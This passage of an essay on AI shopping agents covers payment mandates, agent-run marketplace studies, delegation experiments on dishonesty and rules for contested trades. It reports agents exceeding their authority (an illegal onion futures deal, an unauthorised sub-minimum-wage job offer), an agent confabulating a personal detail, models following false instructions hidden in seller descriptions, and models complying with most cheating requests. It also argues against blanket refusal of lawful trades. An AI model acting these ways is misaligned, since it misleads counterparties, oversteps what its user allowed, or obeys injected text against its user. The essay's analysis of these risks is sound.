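2. The agent finds the tickets, and the seller sends it a signed checkout with the items and the price.
3. The agent signs two "closed mandates" for that checkout, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both are tied to it by a code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout.
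4. The company that holds Nora's card details checks the payment against her limits and releases a credential for it. The card network may check too.
5. The seller checks the purchase against her limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout.
6. The agent receives receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

These steps establish that Nora authorised the purchase, but not that anyone may sell the item. The specification has no rule about which goods may be sold. If Nora approved a mandate to buy a vote, and the seller issued a valid checkout for it, every signature would be valid, and something outside the specification would have to stop the trade.

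| Who or what could stop it | How | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's mandate | Her limits can exclude a type of good or seller | She may want the forbidden good |
| The model | It can refuse to search, bargain or sign | It may not recognise the problem |
| The seller | It can decline the order or bar the agent | Someone selling a forbidden good wants the sale |
| The payment network | It can refuse to serve certain sellers | The seller can disguise the good or take cash |
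| The law | It can punish the buyer, seller or broker | It usually acts afterwards, and it differs between countries |

In ordinary shopping, sellers have considerable power to refuse orders. Businesses that use the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a rival standard that OpenAI has adopted, can decline orders from a particular agent or decline individual transactions. A concert hall could use this power to enforce a limit of four tickets per person. The power to refuse doesn't help when the party with the most reason to object is outside the transaction. If one patient sells another a hospital appointment, the hospital isn't a party to the sale and may never find out about it.

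### How agents behave when they trade

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), agents based on the company's Claude models ran small shops in its offices. An employee asked the shopkeeper agent to agree a price for onions to be bought the following January. A second agent, acting as chief executive, proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the two sides would later exchange the difference from the actual price. If onions had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed $60. American law has banned onion futures since 1958, but neither agent mentioned this until another employee pointed it out. The shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire, also offered someone a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

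Few human shopkeepers would know about the ban on onion futures, and the agents dropped the contract when they learned of it. The episode is more worrying for what it shows about supervision. Anthropic had added the chief executive partly to impose discipline, but it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. The shopkeeper also could not make purchases without a human, which was a better safeguard. Anthropic reported that the shop had turned down orders for sensitive items in the project's first phase, but did not say how many.

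Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let AI agents trade without a human check. Agents for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, bought and sold the employees' belongings in 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. The stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bicycle for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals almost identically for fairness.

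This complicates the fairness objection. Two people can be equally rich and know the same facts about a bicycle, yet one can do worse because her agent bargains badly. She may not notice, so her satisfaction with the deal is poor evidence that it was fair. But the participants were colleagues trading things they could spare, and a few dollars mattered little to them. The same gap would be more serious in a negotiation over a surrogate's fee.

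Agents can also mislead the people they deal with. Two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog at no charge, and neither tried to turn the favour into a sale. But while arranging it, one agent mentioned moving into a new home, a detail that Anthropic calls confabulated. A stranger who gave up something valuable because of an invented story would not have given informed consent.

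Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied a larger market at Microsoft, with agents for up to 100 simulated customers and 300 simulated businesses. They measured each customer's utility from a purchase as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is what the order is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order meets all her requirements and 0 otherwise. When the researchers supplied the best-matching businesses, some models came close to the best possible result. But the agents usually took the first offer. Bansal and colleagues describe an advantage of 10 to 30 times over later offers, though in one setting the least biased model chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5. Some models also sent payments to businesses that had hidden false instructions in their descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted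 almost all such instructions.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The formula's more lasting limitation is that it leaves out everyone except the customer. An agent that maximises it gives no weight to whether a purchase makes somebody else wait longer for a doctor. A rule against such purchases could prevent this, but the agent would have to follow it even when a seller's text contains instructions to break it.

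### Delegating what one would not do oneself

None of these projects measured how often agents agree to illegal or repugnant purchases. The closest evidence concerns lying. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had a machine report for them, about 75 percent were honest if they had to write explicit rules, about 50 percent if they chose example data to train the machine, and about 15 percent if they set a dial between accuracy and profit.

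Köbis and colleagues conclude that people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without explicitly telling it to. The figure for the dial somewhat overstates the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who chose at random would have looked dishonest six times out of seven. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls.

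In later experiments, where people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines and humans to cheat about equally often in the die-roll task, and asked machines only slightly more often in a task about tax. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money, while language models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Adding an explicit ban on the particular lie to the user's own message prevented the models from cheating far more effectively than a general reminder about honesty.

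Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation when people let artificial agents play for them in a game about avoiding a shared loss. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people were no less generous when a partner had chosen to delegate to a language model than when the model had taken over at random.

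The die-roll results probably carry over to purchases in one respect. Telling an agent to "get me seen by a specialist sooner" is like setting the dial, because the user names a goal and need not think about the means, while telling it to "offer other patients money for their appointments" is like writing explicit rules. People who would never tell an agent to buy someone's appointment might still ask to be seen sooner and accept whatever it arranged. A confirmation screen that names the seller and the item makes such an arrangement harder to accept.

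But a purchase can be embarrassing without being wrong. An agent that spares someone the discomfort of asking a pharmacist for a pregnancy test helps her. Almost everyone agrees that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, but people disagree about whether contested commodities should be for sale. If agents make embarrassing purchases easier, some of the extra purchases will be harmless.

### Four kinds of hard case

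The easiest cases for an agent are trades that the law clearly forbids, such as buying a vote or, in most countries, a kidney. The agent still needs to know which law applies, since Iran allows regulated payments to kidney donors.

Location matters more for goods that are legal only in some places, such as paid surrogacy and plasma. A couple whose own country forbids paying a surrogate may ask an agent to find one abroad. The agent has to consider where the couple and the surrogate live and which country will recognise the couple as the child's parents.

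Other trades are legal but widely resented, such as selling a place in a queue. American law on ticket bots, software that buys concert tickets faster than people can, is a useful precedent. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 bans people from getting round the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits and keep the order of sale fair, but it does not ban resale or the use of software to buy a ticket. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the Act in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. In 2024 New York State similarly barred outside platforms from listing restaurant reservations without the restaurant's agreement. Both laws protect the provider's rules for distributing the good, so nobody has to decide whether a dinner reservation should be for sale.

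The last kind does harm only when many people do it. Suppose a town has 300 restaurant tables and 300 couples who each want one. If each couple's agent books three tables and cancels two at the last minute, the first 100 couples take every booking, and 200 tables stand empty while the other 200 couples stay at home. People could always have done this by telephone, but few bothered. A ban on resale would not help because nobody is reselling a booking, but a deposit or a limit on bookings would.

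### Paying strangers for hospital appointments

Suppose Nora has to wait ten weeks to see a skin specialist. She tells her agent that an appointment next week would be worth $500 to her. The agent searches a patients' forum and finds Omar, who has an appointment on Tuesday and would swap it for hers for at least $150. The agent offers him $300. By their own estimates, Omar would gain $150 and Nora $200.

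| Approach | Response to the offer |
|---|---|
| Free exchange | Accepts it if the appointment is Omar's to trade and nobody else loses |
| Brennan and Jaworski | Accept it if Omar may swap with Nora for free |
| Walzer | Objects, because care should follow need and the money moves Nora forward |
| Fairness objection | Applies if Omar agrees because he is poor or does not know how ill he is |
| Corruption objection | Applies if waiting one's turn is part of treating other patients as equals |
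| Radin | Has little objection to trading a fungible appointment, but more to thinking of health as a commodity |
| Satz | Objects if the delay endangers Omar, or if rich patients stop caring about long waits |
| Polanyi | Has no quarrel with one payment, but objects if price comes to govern who gets care |
| Zelizer | Would distinguish a payment between strangers from help between sisters |
| Crowding out | Predicts harm if patients who would have swapped for free start to expect money |
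| Roth | Expects people to resist the payment more than an unpaid swap |

Much of the disagreement depends on facts available to the hospital but not to the agent. If the hospital sets dates by urgency, Omar may have the earlier date because a doctor is worried about him. If he was going to cancel anyway, his place would have gone to the next patient on the list, and by paying for it Nora takes it from that patient. If he only exchanges dates with Nora, nobody else waits longer, but he bears a risk he may be unable to judge.

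The agent should ask the hospital whether it has a cancellation list or allows exchanges, and should not approach patients itself. Brennan and Jaworski could agree where the hospital forbids swaps, because then Omar may not give his place away either. If the hospital allowed unpaid swaps, they would disagree with Walzer, because he would see a reason to forbid payment and they would not.

Agents also increase the scale of the problem. Nora might have asked two people in a waiting room, but her agent can write to 5,000 patients in a minute, and other people's agents can outbid it. Some people would then book appointments they did not need to sell them on. That would be marketization in Agmon's sense, and it could justify a rule against even the first payment, as Agmon's social worker argued about adoption.

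### Which rule an agent should follow

| Rule | Paid surrogacy abroad | Nora's offer to Omar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the law only | Helps if every relevant law allows it | Makes the offer if no law forbids it | Misses harms that the law does not yet cover |
| Follow local norms | Depends on whose norms count | Probably declines | Can enforce a majority's prejudice |
| Ask the user | Explains the risks and lets the couple decide | Makes the offer if Nora confirms it | Other people may bear the cost |
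| Refuse anything contested | Declines | Declines | Blocks lawful trades that may do good |

Obeying the law is the clearest of these rules, though the onion contract shows that an agent can break a law without noticing. Following local norms is less clear because, as Dworkin objected to Walzer, people in one place often disagree about what a good means. A model could estimate the majority view, but that view can be a poor guide, since most people once thought it shameful to sing opera for money.

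Asking the user works well when she bears most of the risk. It also makes her explicitly approve the means, which the die-roll experiments suggest would deter some people. It works badly for Nora's offer, because Nora stands to gain and has no right to consent for the patients behind her.

A reasonable agent would combine the rules according to who might be hurt. It would refuse to help with serious crimes and follow the rules of whoever distributes the good, such as a hospital or a concert hall. If a trade is lawful and mainly affects those who agree to it, the agent would explain what it knows and let the user decide. This does not prevent the harm that many agents do together, because each sees only its own user's request. Limits on mass offers and bookings have to come from the institutions that receive them or from the law.

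### The case against agents that enforce contested morality

Some people would want agents to go further and refuse any trade that many people find degrading. The main argument against this is that it would give too much power to the few companies that supply the models behind most agents. If those models would not help with lawful surrogacy or paid plasma donation, the companies would have imposed something close to a ban that no legislature had passed. Walzer's own theory counts against this, because skill at building language models does not qualify a company to decide who may become a parent, just as skill at selling phones did not qualify Apple and Google to decide public health policy.

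Such refusals would also affect poorer people more. A rich couple can hire a lawyer to arrange a surrogacy, while a couple who rely on a cheap agent may have no other help. Some refusals would also be mistakes. An agent that followed respectable American opinion in the early nineteenth century might have refused to arrange life insurance.

A company can reply that refusing to help with a trade is different from forbidding it, since users remain free to make the trade themselves. That is true while trading without an agent is easy, but it will become less convincing if sellers come to deal mainly with agents. Refusal may also achieve little where it is most needed. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose between agents based on the agents' past reports preferred the dishonest ones. Buyers who want a forbidden good can likewise look for a model that will help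 them get it. The case against refusal is strongest for lawful trades between informed adults. It does not extend to buying votes, because other citizens have a claim that those votes not be for sale.

### Who is responsible

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, already lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. A user who gives an agent her card and a spending limit should therefore expect its purchases to bind her. Anthropic went too far when it wrote, in its account of the employees' marketplace, that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet".

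Businesses are also responsible for what their systems tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but few are likely to let a company avoid liability by blaming its software.

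Responsibility is less clear when an agent does something neither its user nor its developer intended. Suppose Nora's agent bribes a receptionist to move her up the list. Many crimes require intent, and Nora asked only to be seen sooner. AP2's signed mandates would show what she authorised, which could clear her if the agent exceeded her limits. But they could also protect a user who kept her instructions vague on purpose. A court might then have to decide whether the user or the developer should have foreseen the bribe.

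How far a user's permission extends is also unsettled. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent entered Amazon's site disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that the agent was acting for customers who were entitled to shop there. A hospital that wanted to keep agents out of its booking system would face the same dispute with Nora, who is entitled to book an appointment and may see no difference between booking it herself and having her agent do it.
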